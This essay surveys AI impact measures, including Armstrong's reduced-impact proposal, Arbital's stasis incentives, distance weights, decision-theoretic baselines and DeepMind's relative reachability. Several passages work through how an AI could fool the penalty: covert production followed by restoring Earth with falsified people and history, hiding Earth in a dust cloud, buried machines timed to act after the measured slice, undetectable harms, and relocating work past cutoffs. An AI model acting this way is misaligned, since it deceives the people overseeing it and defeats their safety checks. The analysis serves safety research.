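Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (November 2013) no longer uses antimatter. It begins with the thought that if we come back in 50 years and find no evidence that a certain Mr Y ever existed, he probably had very little impact. Under the proposal, the AI should be equally hard to detect.

The evidence comes from a slice of the future about a metre thick, made up of every point 50 years from now, measured as proper time along the path of any freely moving object. Leaving aside black holes and similar complications, nothing can get from the present to a point 60 years away without crossing this slice. S stands for the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, with some noise added.

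Nobody will ever collect S, and after a takeover there might be nobody left to try. The examination is therefore hypothetical. Armstrong imagines P, an idealised version of the AI's own reasoning with almost unlimited memory and time, examining S for signs of the AI. The real AI has only a bounded version, P′. It can't compute P's conclusions, but it can estimate, for example, how uncertain P would still be. The quantity it has to estimate is the likelihood ratio

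P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

where X is the signal that turns the AI on and B is what was known about the world beforehand. A ratio close to 1 means that S contains little evidence either way, and a large ratio means that the AI left obvious traces. The penalty is the AI's estimate of the average ratio.

This handles Manfred's case better than R does. Suppose S would show a takeover with probability 0.01 if the AI runs and 10⁻³⁰ if it doesn't. When S shows a takeover, the ratio is 10²⁸, and a 1% chance of that raises the average ratio to about 10²⁶. However, a 1% chance of leaving a harmless but unmistakable trace would have the same effect.

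The data must be noisy because Armstrong assumes deterministic physics. Given the exact position and velocity of every particle, P could reconstruct the past perfectly and always determine whether the AI had run. The ratio would then be enormous for every action, including doing nothing. Armstrong thinks a little noise is enough to make the past uncertain.

He also puts the AI in a private room, because a public launch would leave evidence everywhere. After an hour, the AI's mind is overwritten and the room is shaken vigorously. The AI is free to leave, and the room only makes it possible for the AI to behave as though it had never existed.

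Armstrong admits that without a task, this is a very complicated way of making the AI do nothing. His example of a useful task is aiming a giant laser on the Moon at a comet headed for Earth. Saving the planet would be visible in any slice, so he exempts the aiming coordinates from the comparison, much as the later paper exempts the message O. Some tasks need no exemption. For example, if a steady stream of paperclips flows through the room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI can add a few that no one could detect 50 years later.

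But undetectable effects can still be harmful. Armstrong suggests that an AI could undetectably make people's deaths more pleasant, but it could presumably also undetectably make them worse. A commenter added that the AI could simulate human beings without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, an hour of their suffering in a private room would add nothing to the penalty once the evidence was gone.

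### Acting freely for 49 years

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* raised a more direct objection. The penalty applies only at the slice, so an AI could act freely for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the region around Earth to the state it would have had without the AI. If the task rewards paperclips whenever they exist, 49 years of production might justify the effort of restoration.

Armstrong replied that the restoration would have to fool a reasoner more intelligent than the AI. The AI would have to return materials to their places, recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories of long lives. This may be a little easier than it sounds, because any history that P considered about as likely without the AI would do, not just the exact one that would have happened.

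Light is a harder problem because nothing the AI sends after it can catch up. By the time the restoration starts, light from the AI's factories has been travelling for up to 49 years. In flat space, light that leaves Earth one year after the start crosses the slice about 1,250 light years away, while light that leaves after 49 years crosses it about one light year away. Both crossing points are in S. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors in advance, but Armstrong points out that it would then have to hide the mirrors and the material they were made from.

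To make the deception harder still, he suggested reducing the noise in S with distance from Earth, so that the data would be blurred nearby and very fine far away. Distant regions matter here because they hold a record of what happened on Earth. The exact motion of a grain of dust 1,000 light years away can be useful evidence even if nobody values the dust itself.

Finer distant data would also reveal harmless activity. A 100-watt computer that runs for an hour gives off 360,000 joules of heat, which Earth eventually radiates into space as roughly 2 × 10²⁵ infrared photons. If the data about those photons were precise enough, P might infer that the computer had been on. Armstrong's suggestion therefore partly undoes the noise he added to stop P from reconstructing the past.

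Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. An AI that did the same for 49 years would release nearly 10¹⁷ times as much heat as the computer, so some level of noise could hide the computer but not the industry. Armstrong's reply is therefore strong against an AI that builds on a planetary scale, but weaker against one that starts an epidemic, because that might need little more energy than the computer and could look natural in a blurred record.

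The commenter asked how large an error would be acceptable in a person's position, if one metre is acceptable for a star on the other side of the galaxy and the data are supposed to be noisier near Earth. An error of many metres would hide much of what matters to people. How serious this is depends on how the noise works, since blurring people's positions need not hide whether they are alive.

The commenter also found a way to use the exemption for the coordinates. The AI could aim the laser so that the comet broke up into a dense cloud of dust around Earth, hiding the planet from the rest of the universe for 49 years. The comparison world contains the same coordinates and therefore the same cloud, so the cloud would not be evidence of the AI. The AI would then only have to restore Earth. Armstrong called this an interesting thought that he would have to consider further. Dust warms up and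 radiates, so very heavy industry underneath it might still show in precise data, but the cloud would block the detailed images his reply relied on.

### Effects that begin after the slice

An AI could also avoid detectable effects within the slice and cause them later. The same commenter worried that the AI might bias the world in ways too subtle for P to detect, perhaps by changing the odds that people develop some other AI, and proposed a second slice at 60 years, when the bias might be large enough to detect. Armstrong liked the idea and suggested extending the slice to cover the whole period between the two dates.

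In a deterministic world, the complete state of the slice determines everything afterwards. If a takeover begins in year 55, its cause must already exist in year 50, perhaps as a dormant machine buried in a desert. P would detect the machine if the data were exact. A delayed effect can escape detection only if noise hides its cause, but Armstrong needs the noise so that harmless actions can go undetected. He proposes making the data finer with distance, which leaves the most noise near Earth, where the AI would probably find it easiest to hide something.

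A thicker slice allows ten more years for the buried machine's effects to show. However, the AI knows where the slice ends and could set the timer for year 61. The commenter wanted to extend the slice forever but thought the growing uncertainty in S made this virtually impossible, and suggested relaxing the required certainty as time passes. The region F from February has no end date, so a takeover in year 61 would count if the master could foresee it. But using F relies on the master's own forecast, and no stronger reasoner checks for what the master overlooks.

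The commenter also suggested starting the slice only an hour after the AI, to leave less time for it to cause trouble. Armstrong had chosen 50 years so that all traces of the room's contents would have faded. He was willing to start earlier if something thoroughly destroyed those contents, but that would again require the bomb and the gas, which he had hoped to avoid.

### How much data it takes to find the AI

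Noise is hard to set correctly, and even a harmless computer leaves some evidence. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes an alternative that Armstrong developed with Yudkowsky, which measures how much evidence P needs. Two computers run in similarly shielded rooms. One calculates the digits of e until someone deletes the program, and the other runs Clippy, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A hypothetical superintelligence then samples data at random from the universe 50 years later. Clippy has reduced impact if the superintelligence would need as much data to reach a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 about Clippy as about the other program.

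If Clippy had filled the universe with paperclips, a small sample would be enough to reveal it, because the sample would include paperclips, planetary crusts stripped of iron ore and light from giant factories. But Clippy could cheat by finding out whether the other program had run and spreading the news across its future light cone. Both programs would then be equally easy to detect, and both would have an enormous impact. Armstrong's tentative remedy is to count only evidence for the other program that is not also evidence for Clippy.

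Armstrong and Levinstein drop the second computer. They first define undetectability as a zero expected difference between the probabilities of the slice's contents with and without the AI, and then concede that an unbounded reasoner with the full slice might always detect the AI. So they give P a random fraction ρ of the data, written g(ρ), and increase ρ until the evidence is strong enough:

R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g(ρ) | X, b) / P(g(ρ) | ¬X, b)] > 10, or E′[P(g(ρ) | ¬X, b) / P(g(ρ) | X, b)] > 10

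Here E′ is the real AI's estimate of the average, and b is the background information. The authors say the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary.

For example, suppose the slice contains a million items of data and each one P reads adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio reaches 10 when the logarithm reaches 2.30, which takes about 230 items, so ρ is about 0.00023. The table compares this with a plan that leaves traces everywhere and two quieter ones. The last column shows a possible correction, explained below.

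| Added to the log ratio by each item | Items needed | ρ | −log₁₀ ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.000003 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | about 230 | 0.00023 | 3.6 |
| 0.00001 | about 230,000 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million | none | none |

The calculation assumes that every item contributes equally. Some items would be much more revealing than others, and because the formula averages the ratio itself, a few samples with very high ratios could push the average past 10 sooner.

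The table also shows that ρ rises as impact falls, so it can't be used as R in U = u − μR without a change. With μ = 1, the plan that leaves traces everywhere would lose 0.000003 and the quiet plan in the third row would lose 0.23, so the AI would have a reason to make itself conspicuous. A plan that P could never detect has no value of ρ, so its penalty would be undefined.

Armstrong and Levinstein don't give a conversion. Using 1 − ρ would put the plans in the right order, but the first two would score almost the same, at 0.999997 and 0.99977. The logarithm in the last column separates them better, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1, so an undetectable plan could reasonably score zero as well. With μ = 0.2, the penalties for the first three plans would be about 1.1, 0.7 and 0.1. If the task is worth at most 1, the first plan is worse than doing nothing, while the third is still worthwhile.

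A random sample also needs a rule about where to draw the data. The slice in the paper is 50 "time-like" years away, and if this means proper time in every direction, as it did in 2013, the slice extends through the whole affectable universe. Nearly all of a uniform sample would then come from other galaxies. The slice reaches Andromeda only about four hours after the first light from the AI arrives there, so data from Andromeda could show only what the AI did in its first four hours. Data from more distant galaxies would show even less. If the AI waited a day before taking over the solar system, almost all of the data would contain no sign of the takeover.

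Limiting the sample to the solar system would help, but it could miss what an AI did with probes sent to another star. The Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of Earth, so even within the solar system, a uniform sample of particles would rarely include one from Earth. Designers would have to sample some places more heavily than others, and so decide how much each region counts.

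## Whether distant and unaffectable regions should count (2015 to 2017)

Designers who measure impact as a distance between outcomes also have to decide how much each region counts. Giving all matter equal weight can push an AI to interfere with other galaxies, while giving distant matter no weight lets it do anything there without penalty. Regions that no action can influence should add nothing to the penalty. This holds under some formulas, but under others these regions weaken the penalty for nearby effects.

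### One distance for every world model

In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky considers a penalty on how far an AI's actions move atoms. The penalty would fall to zero if the AI concluded that the world contains only quarks and no atoms. He therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, a single distance measure that works in any model the AI might adopt. It would add up the movements of quarks in a model made of quarks, and measure changes on the board in a model made of chess moves. Designers could then check for low-impact behaviour early in development, while the AI's model was still crude.

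Let o and o′ be two outcomes that the AI's choices could produce in its current model. The distance ‖o − o′‖ follows the standard rules: it is zero only if the outcomes are identical, it is the same in both directions, and going by way of a third outcome is never shorter. The designers choose one policy, π₀, to stand for doing nothing. The penalty on any other policy π is proportional to

E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖]

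which is the average distance between the outcome of doing nothing and the outcome of π.

Nobody has written down such a distance, and Yudkowsky notes that the requirement already sounds far from trivial. Even with such a distance, chaos could still saturate the penalty, as in the hurricane example. The distance would also treat all places alike, so moving a gram of gas by a metre in another galaxy would count as much as moving a gram of someone's brain by a metre. If each of the 20 billion affectable galaxies has the mass of 100 billion Suns, Earth holds about one part in 7 × 10²⁶ of the matter that the penalty covers.

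### Why an AI might spread across galaxies to change less

In Yudkowsky's example, people ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and it spreads across galaxies. It does this because of a stasis incentive, a motive to keep the world (here, everything outside human bodies) on its baseline course even if that takes large interventions.

Some invented numbers show how the motive arises. Suppose curing cancer adds 1 to the penalty. The AI's work also disturbs other galaxies very slightly through light and gravity, and chaos amplifies the disturbance until each of the 20 billion galaxies adds 1 as well. If the AI cures cancer and stays at home, the penalty is about 20 billion. If it also sends out a fleet that undoes nine-tenths of the disturbance, the penalty is about 2 billion. Doing nothing would carry a penalty of 0, but the AI has been told to cure cancer, so it sends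 the fleet.

The problem remains if the cure is optional and has a value of 1. The fleet plan beats doing nothing once the weight μ falls below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas curing cancer and staying at home beats doing nothing only below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. So if designers gradually lowered μ from a very high value, the first useful plan the agent would choose is the one with the intergalactic fleet.

The AI's influence spreads at the speed of light, and by Ord's reckoning, craft travelling at a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. At that speed, the fleet could restore at most 20 million galaxies and cut the penalty by 0.1%. That would still reduce the penalty by up to 20 million, while the cure adds only 1, so the AI would send the fleet unless building it caused more disturbance than it removed.

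The AI may also be unable to predict the course it is supposed to restore, in which case it might do better to hold matter still. Suppose that a gas cloud's position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ under either policy, and that the AI treats the two positions as unrelated. If it leaves the cloud alone, the average distance between them is about 1.13σ. If it pins the cloud at its average position, the distance falls to about 0.80σ. Pinning matter in this way could lead an AI to the kind of outcome Arbital warns about, where a naive measure has its minimum somewhere strange, such as a universe in which all matter is frozen in place.

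Yudkowsky also mentions a version that compares each atom's position with its mean expected position under the null policy. This version penalizes doing nothing, because an undisturbed atom is still about 0.80σ from its mean on average, while an atom pinned at the mean scores zero. Even an AI with no task would therefore have a reason to travel outwards and pin atoms. Christiano's point that a capped task can never justify a large penalty would not help, because pinning atoms leads to a lower penalty than doing nothing.

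An AI may also have an incentive to offset consequences that people wanted. In Yudkowsky's example, it cures cancer and then keeps Earth's annual death statistics constant. The same can happen with distant regions. Suppose people use a low-impact AI to make it less likely that another AI will consume the galaxies, and the probability falls from 20% to 15%. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, the expected difference is a billion galaxies, although Yudkowsky thinks the measure should score this as low impact. The AI could reduce its penalty by raising the probability again, and he suggests it might even build randomised generators of hostile AIs to do so.

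### Cutoffs and weights that fall with distance

Leaving distant matter out of the penalty would remove the motive for the fleet, but also a safeguard. According to Arbital's page on safe impact measures, designers might not need to teach an AI everything that people value, because a simple quantity such as "impact on everything" could serve as an upper limit on the impact on the things people care about. If the penalty excludes a region, that limit no longer covers anything of value there, including the lives of people who might settle it later.

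The page also proposes an "Omni Test", which imagines that the AI suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. A safe measure should still give a high score to any plan that would intuitively have a large influence on the future. A measure with a hard cutoff one light year from Earth fails because the AI could rearrange everything beyond the cutoff without penalty. The page also suggests that aliens trying to solve the problem would probably arrive at a measure that people would consider safe too, but Earth would be outside a cutoff around the aliens' own planet.

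A cutoff also gives the AI a reason to move its work beyond the cutoff. Suppose a factory would incur a penalty of 5 near Earth but none around Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years away, and that launching the equipment subtracts 0.1. If the factory is worth 0.95 and μ = 1, the AI builds it at Proxima. Arbital describes this as a general pattern in which, if a penalty blocks the best plan, the next best may be a similar plan that exploits a gap in the definition. A cap on the task score weakens this incentive, since a limited task such as making a thousand paperclips rarely requires work at another star. But an AI might still build a vast computer there to become slightly more certain that it had finished the task.

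Designers could instead multiply each change by a weight w(r) that falls with its distance r from Earth. The weight has to fall steeply to keep the total finite, because there is more matter farther out. If matter is evenly spread and equally disturbed, a thin shell at distance r contributes an amount proportional to r²w(r). With w = 1/r², shells of equal thickness contribute equally, so the total keeps growing with the size of the region. With w = 1/r³, it still grows without limit, though slowly. The distant total is finite if the weight falls faster than 1/r³ by a higher power of r, or if it falls exponentially as e^(−r/L), where L is a length the designers choose.

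Even the exponential weight counts distant regions more than one might expect. If matter is spread evenly, as before, only 8% of the total comes from within L, and half comes from beyond 2.7L. Real matter is much denser in the solar system than in the space around it, which shifts some of the weight back towards nearby regions.

A smooth weight avoids the sudden drop at a boundary but still reduces the penalty for distant damage. With L = 1 light year, a change at Proxima counts for 1.4% of the same change on Earth, so the factory's penalty falls from 5 to 0.07. Designers would also have to measure r from a fixed place. If they measured it from the AI, the AI could travel ten light years and reduce the weight of everything on Earth to less than 0.005%.

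The strongest reason for using a weight is that improbable disasters can otherwise dominate the penalty. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing a self-copying probe that converts all 20 billion affectable galaxies. Without a weight, this adds 20 galaxies' worth of change to the expected penalty, which could dwarf everything the AI does on Earth. Yudkowsky warns that if the penalty grows faster than the probability shrinks, an AI may spend all its effort on making tiny chances even smaller. Some caution about self-copying probes is welcome, but an AI that worked only on preventing them would be useless for other tasks.

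A steep weight is therefore better than a cutoff, and it can make the intergalactic fleet not worth launching. It does not remove stasis incentives on Earth, which arise from penalising every departure from a baseline, whatever its distance. The AI could still control the weather, edit its programmers or hold death rates constant.

Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, listing a plan's large effects in order of size so that human operators can approve or reject them. This might work well for distant regions. The operators would learn about the factory at Proxima, and if the measure were not part of the AI's goal, the AI would gain nothing by restoring galaxies.

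### Why unaffectable regions cancel, and when they do not

No weight or cutoff should be needed for regions outside the AI's future light cone, because the AI cannot affect them. The argument relies on an intervention, written do(π), which sets the AI's policy from outside and leaves everything before it unchanged. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain that an intervention changes the probabilities of whatever is causally downstream of it and nothing upstream.

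Let B be the contents of an unaffectable region. Since nothing in B is downstream of the AI's policy,

P(B | do(π)) = P(B | do(π₀)) = P(B)

Region B has the same probability distribution whatever the AI does. If the penalty compares B's distributions under two policies, the difference is exactly zero, however large or valuable B is.

Whether B adds to a penalty on the distance between outcomes depends on how the AI pairs those outcomes. If the AI imagines one universe and works out how each policy would unfold in it, B is identical under both policies and adds nothing. If it instead draws one complete universe at random for π₀ and another for π, chance events in B will turn out differently in the two draws, and B will add an average distance c that has nothing to do with the AI.

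If the total distance is the sum of the local and remote distances, c is the same for all policies and doesn't change their ranking. But if designers exempt idleness from the penalty, every active plan would carry an extra penalty of μc, so an AI whose task is worth at most 1 would stay idle whenever μc exceeded 1.

The constant is a bigger problem if designers combine the distances in another way. The Euclidean norm squares the parts, adds them and takes the square root, while the maximum norm keeps only the largest part. The table shows how the penalty changes when the remote part is 1,000 and the AI increases its local change from 1 to 10.

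| Rule for combining the parts | Penalty for a local change of 1 | Penalty for a local change of 10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,001 | 1,010 | 9 |
| Euclidean norm | 1,000.0005 | 1,000.05 | about 0.05 |
| Maximum norm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The Euclidean norm penalizes the extra damage about 180 times less than the sum does. The maximum norm adds no penalty for it until the local damage exceeds 1,000.

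The problem grows with the AI's knowledge of astronomy. A million remote quantities that each differ by 1 give a Euclidean distance of 1,000. If a better model contains a hundred million such quantities, the distance rises to 10,000, and the extra local damage adds only about 0.005 to it. The AI would become less careful about local damage because it had learned more about places it can never influence. Designers can prevent this by making the AI compare both policies within one universe, or by excluding the remote region from the measure.

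Regions that an agent cannot affect can alter even Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which is the largest change in the probability of any cell. If their list of variables includes a fair coin toss in an unreachable galaxy, each cell splits into a heads version and a tails version, and every change in probability is halved. Ten such coins divide the penalty by 1,024. The ranking of plans stays the same, but a μ that designers had tuned to the shorter list would be 1,024 times too small. The penalty would not shrink if the remote variables were predictable, or if it added up the changes over all cells.

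Including an unaffectable region in the comparison can also reveal a local change that the penalty would otherwise miss. Suppose that a random event long ago sent the same signal, 0 or 1 with equal probability, to Earth and to a galaxy that is now out of reach. The signal sets a switch on Earth, which the AI can leave alone or reverse. Either way, the switch is equally likely to end up at 0 or 1, so comparing the probabilities for Earth alone gives a difference of zero. But the switch always matches the record in the distant galaxy if the AI leaves it alone, and never matches if the AI reverses it. Comparing the joint probabilities for the two places therefore gives a total difference of 2, the maximum.

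This matters for Armstrong's defence against butterfly effects, which relied on the AI's ignorance. If the list of variables contains enough records of the random inputs, and the AI understands how the event depends on them, the interference shows up again as a change in the relationship between the event and the records.

### Learning about a region without affecting it

The comparison so far has used interventions, but Armstrong and Levinstein condition on whether the signal turns the AI on (X) or fails to (¬X). Conditioning on an event means updating all beliefs, including those about its causes, as if one had learned that the event happened.

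A region can therefore count through correlation alone. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a burst of radiation reached both the AI's wire and a galaxy that is now out of reach. The signal fails half the time if there was a burst and 0.1% of the time if there was not. The probability of a burst is then about 33% given that the signal fails and about 0.05% given that it gets through. A conditional comparison would show a large difference in the galaxy's history, although the AI did nothing to it.

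Good randomisation prevents this. If the interruption of the signal has no cause in common with anything else the measure covers, conditioning on X gives the same probabilities as intervening on X. MacDermott and colleagues make the related point that researchers could in principle estimate causal effects by assigning actions at random, as in a medical trial. The noisy gas around Armstrong and Levinstein's wire serves much the same purpose.

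The AI's own choice of policy is not random, however, and whether to condition on it is a long-standing dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, whose second edition dates from 1983. As *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes Jeffrey's method, an agent evaluates an action by taking its expected utility conditional on the statement that it performs the action. Causal decision theory uses an intervention instead. MacDermott and colleagues write the two quantities as

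E[U | D = d, observations] and E[U | do(D = d), observations]

where D is the decision, d is one of the options and U is the utility.

### A distant copy that makes the same choice

Causal and evidential decision theory differ most clearly over copies. *Can you control the past* discusses a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the two far apart, and have them play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. In this game, betraying the other player pays more whatever that player does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A causal decision theorist betrays its copy because its choice cannot influence what the copy does. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because its own cooperation is proof that the copy will cooperate too.

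Suppose an AI on Earth is considering building a factory with an impact of 5, and its copy in an unaffectable galaxy faces the same choice. If the AI calculates the penalty by intervening on its own action, the copy's behaviour stays fixed and the penalty is 5. If it conditions on its action instead, building a factory implies that the copy builds one too, and the penalty is 10. With an imperfect copy, which builds with probability 0.9 if the AI builds and 0.1 if it does not, conditioning gives a remote penalty of (0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = 4 and a total of 9.

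These figures assume an inaction baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use a baseline in which the AI never came on. Under that baseline, the copy adds nothing to the measured impact, even with conditioning. The copy has its own switch and cannot see whether X happened on Earth, so it builds its factory in either case and the factory cancels out of the comparison.

Armstrong had used this kind of cancellation for another purpose in his 2015 post *Acausal trade barriers*. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that never interact but can each reason about what the other will do. In his example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples, and they have no causal contact. Each can cooperate by making ten of the items the other values, or defect by making one of the items it values itself. Both know they are identical apart from their locations and goals, so each expects the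 other to make the same choice. They cooperate because each then gets ten of the items it values, rather than the one it would get if both defected.

Armstrong then replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

where X is the event that turns Clippy on, and he does the same for Stapley. If both cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips whether or not Clippy comes on, so p′ is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, the only paperclip is the one that Clippy makes, so p′ = 1 − 0 = 1. Both now defect. The subtraction removes whatever an agent gains from a distant partner and keeps what it produces by its own actions.

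One reader of the post objected that the subtraction might encourage an agent to replace other agents with its own subagents, so that it could claim their output as its impact. Another asked about trading partners that can check whether the agent exists. A partner in an unaffectable region cannot check by observation, because news of X would have to travel there faster than light. It could check by running a detailed simulation of the agent, since the partner would then decide whether X occurs inside the simulation.

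### Arguments for conditioning and for intervening

The best-known case for the evidential side is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Agents who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000. Taking only the closed box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that with high enough stakes, even a predictor barely better than chance creates this kind of problem.

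Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. MacDermott and colleagues think the theory's greatest appeal is that it seems bizarre to choose an action for any reason other than its causal effect.

Both arguments also apply to impact. An evidentialist would say that if an AI's copies do whatever it does, a universe in which it builds a factory contains many factories, and an AI meant to change the universe little should count them all. A causalist would say that the AI cannot alter what happens in the other galaxies, so penalizing it for what happens there only discourages useful work here. With a million perfect copies, conditioning on the AI's action multiplies the penalty on every plan by about a million, which would leave the AI idle unless its task score grew in the same way.

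Conditioning has another problem, which is especially serious for impact measures. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that a sufficiently accurate model gives probability zero to any action the agent will not take, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. If the probability is merely tiny, the action may be evidence that something has gone wrong, such as cosmic rays damaging the agent. An impact measure requires a prediction of what would happen if the AI did nothing, but a working AI may almost never do nothing. The most likely explanation for its inaction might then be a power cut or a damaged circuit, and conditioning on inaction would produce a baseline that includes the fault.

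Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline has a milder form of the same weakness. They want X to be almost certain, and recognise that if the signal failed, people would probably doubt their estimates and try again to turn the AI on. They suggest adapting the method of *Acausal trade barriers* so that the AI ignores those later attempts.

Functional decision theory offers a position between the two. It evaluates an action by what would follow if the agent's decision function gave that result everywhere it runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes this as surgery on a variable that represents a logical fact about the function, whereas causal decision theory operates on a physical fact about the agent's body. The distant copy's factory then counts, because the same function produces it, but the galaxy hit by radiation does not. The claim that an intervention leaves unaffectable regions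 unchanged therefore holds only for physical causation. MacDermott and colleagues show that in a graph of logical causes, changing one twin's policy also changes the other's.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) suggests that correlations of the radiation kind may matter less for an AI's choices than they do for the signal that turns it on. The paper analyses the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. It adds the agent's decision theory and its model of the world to the causal graph, and assumes that the lesion affects neither. The lesion then cannot affect the choice of an agent that chooses purely by calculating from that theory and model. By the same reasoning, a distant region should correlate with such an AI's choice only if the two share something that shapes the AI's program or its information, most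 obviously when the region contains a copy of the AI.

Physical intervention seems the better choice for an unaffectable region, because it gives a well-defined baseline and counts only the changes the AI makes. It works less well for copies that share a planet. Yudkowsky, crediting Armstrong, describes two AIs that divide a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do the same work, so each finds that it has almost no impact even though their combined impact is large. Intervening on one AI's action reproduces this mistake. Conditioning could correct it if the AIs are similar enough that one being idle is evidence that the other is idle too. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline would not correct it if the two AIs have independent switches, because the second AI would still be on when the first one's signal failed.

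### If the universe is infinite

The affectable universe may contain a finite number of galaxies while space as a whole is infinite. Nick Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" (2011) examines what this would mean for theories that judge acts by the total value of the world. Bostrom does not discuss impact measures, but the arithmetic is similar. If a universe contains infinitely many good things, adding a finite number leaves the total infinite. If it also contains infinitely many bad things, the total is undefined. These theories then seem to imply that no act is better or worse than any other, a problem Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

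To see the parallel, suppose the places in an infinite universe are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has a reading of 1 in the baseline. The AI changes one reading from 1 to 3. The total is infinite with or without the change, so subtracting one total from the other gives no definite answer. The average over the first n places is 1 in the baseline and 1 + 2/n with the change, so the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. It would shrink to zero even if the AI had changed a billion places. But if the AI subtracts the readings place by place and adds up the differences, it gets 2.

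When there are infinitely many gains and losses, their total value can depend on the order in which they are added, because they may cancel differently. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, a 2018 conference abstract, discusses an approach that adds up value in order of its position in space and time. One world is better than another if its running total overtakes the other's and stays ahead forever. The abstract acknowledges that this makes location morally relevant, which departs from traditional consequentialism. An impact measure that adds the sizes of changes, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, needs no special order because nothing cancels, so the sum is the same in any order, whether finite or infinite.

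The sum of the changes could still be infinite. Changes that shrink as 1/n² add up to about 1.64, but changes that shrink only as 1/n add up without limit. If the agent can affect only a finite number of galaxies, the sum at any one moment is finite, but the sum over time can still be infinite, since a change of 1 in every future year adds up to infinity. Designers would therefore need an end date or a weight that falls with time.

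Uncertainty about cosmology can also make the expected penalty infinite. This happens if the AI gives even a tiny probability to a theory in which its actions would have an infinite total effect. Bostrom uses the term "fanaticism" for a similar problem in ethics, where the slightest chance of an infinite effect overrides every finite consideration. Reducing the weight of effects steeply enough with distance, or capping the penalty, would keep the expected penalty finite.

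Infinite space also makes the choice of comparison more important. If the AI draws a separate universe for each policy, the remote constant c can become infinite, and the penalty then no longer distinguishes between plans. Conditioning on the AI's own choice fails in much the same way if the universe contains infinitely many copies of the AI, because each factory it builds is evidence that its copies build infinitely many more. If the AI instead compares policies by physical intervention within a single universe, the part it cannot affect is the same under each policy and adds nothing to the sum of differences, even if that part contains infinitely many galaxies.

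## Measuring which states stay reachable (2018 to 2020)

Any measure that adds up changes across the universe needs a rule for how much each place counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure that seems to need no such rule, because it compares what the agent could do from each of two states of the world rather than the states themselves. A galaxy that the agent can never alter should then have no effect on the measure, because no action can take away an ability the agent never had.

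Whether it drops out depends on how the agent's model describes the world. If the model includes a clock, the simplest version of the measure penalizes moving a vase as much as burning down the house. The better version avoids this problem, but including twenty distant facts that the agent cannot change in the model makes its penalties about a million times smaller.

### From states to what the agent can reach from them

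The researchers, all at the AI company DeepMind, use a Markov decision process. This is a model made up of states, actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. A state describes everything in the model at one moment, such as the position of a robot and the condition of a vase. At every step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and d is the deviation measure. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, as μ did in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

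The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent needs exactly three steps and γ_r is 0.99, the reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if no policy ever reaches y. With γ_r = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy.

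The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, uses only the baseline state:

d_UR(s_t; s′_t) = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

A single irreversible act brings this to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. An account of the work from the Future of Life Institute calls this the "what the hell effect". Relative reachability avoids it by averaging over all the states in the model, S:

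d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

For each state s, the agent pays for any reachability it has lost compared with the baseline. Gains don't reduce the penalty.

Suppose a room contains two vases that nobody can mend, and the baseline is to leave both alone. The four possible states are both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Krakovna and colleagues work out the penalty for breaking one vase, and the same method gives the penalty for breaking both.

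| What the agent breaks | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability, γ_r = 1 | Relative reachability, γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4975 |
| Both vases | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.745 |

After breaking the first vase, the agent can no longer reach "both whole" or "only the second broken". From the baseline, these states had reachabilities of 1 and 0.99, so the discounted penalty is 1.99/4. The other two states are now closer, but this does not affect the penalty.

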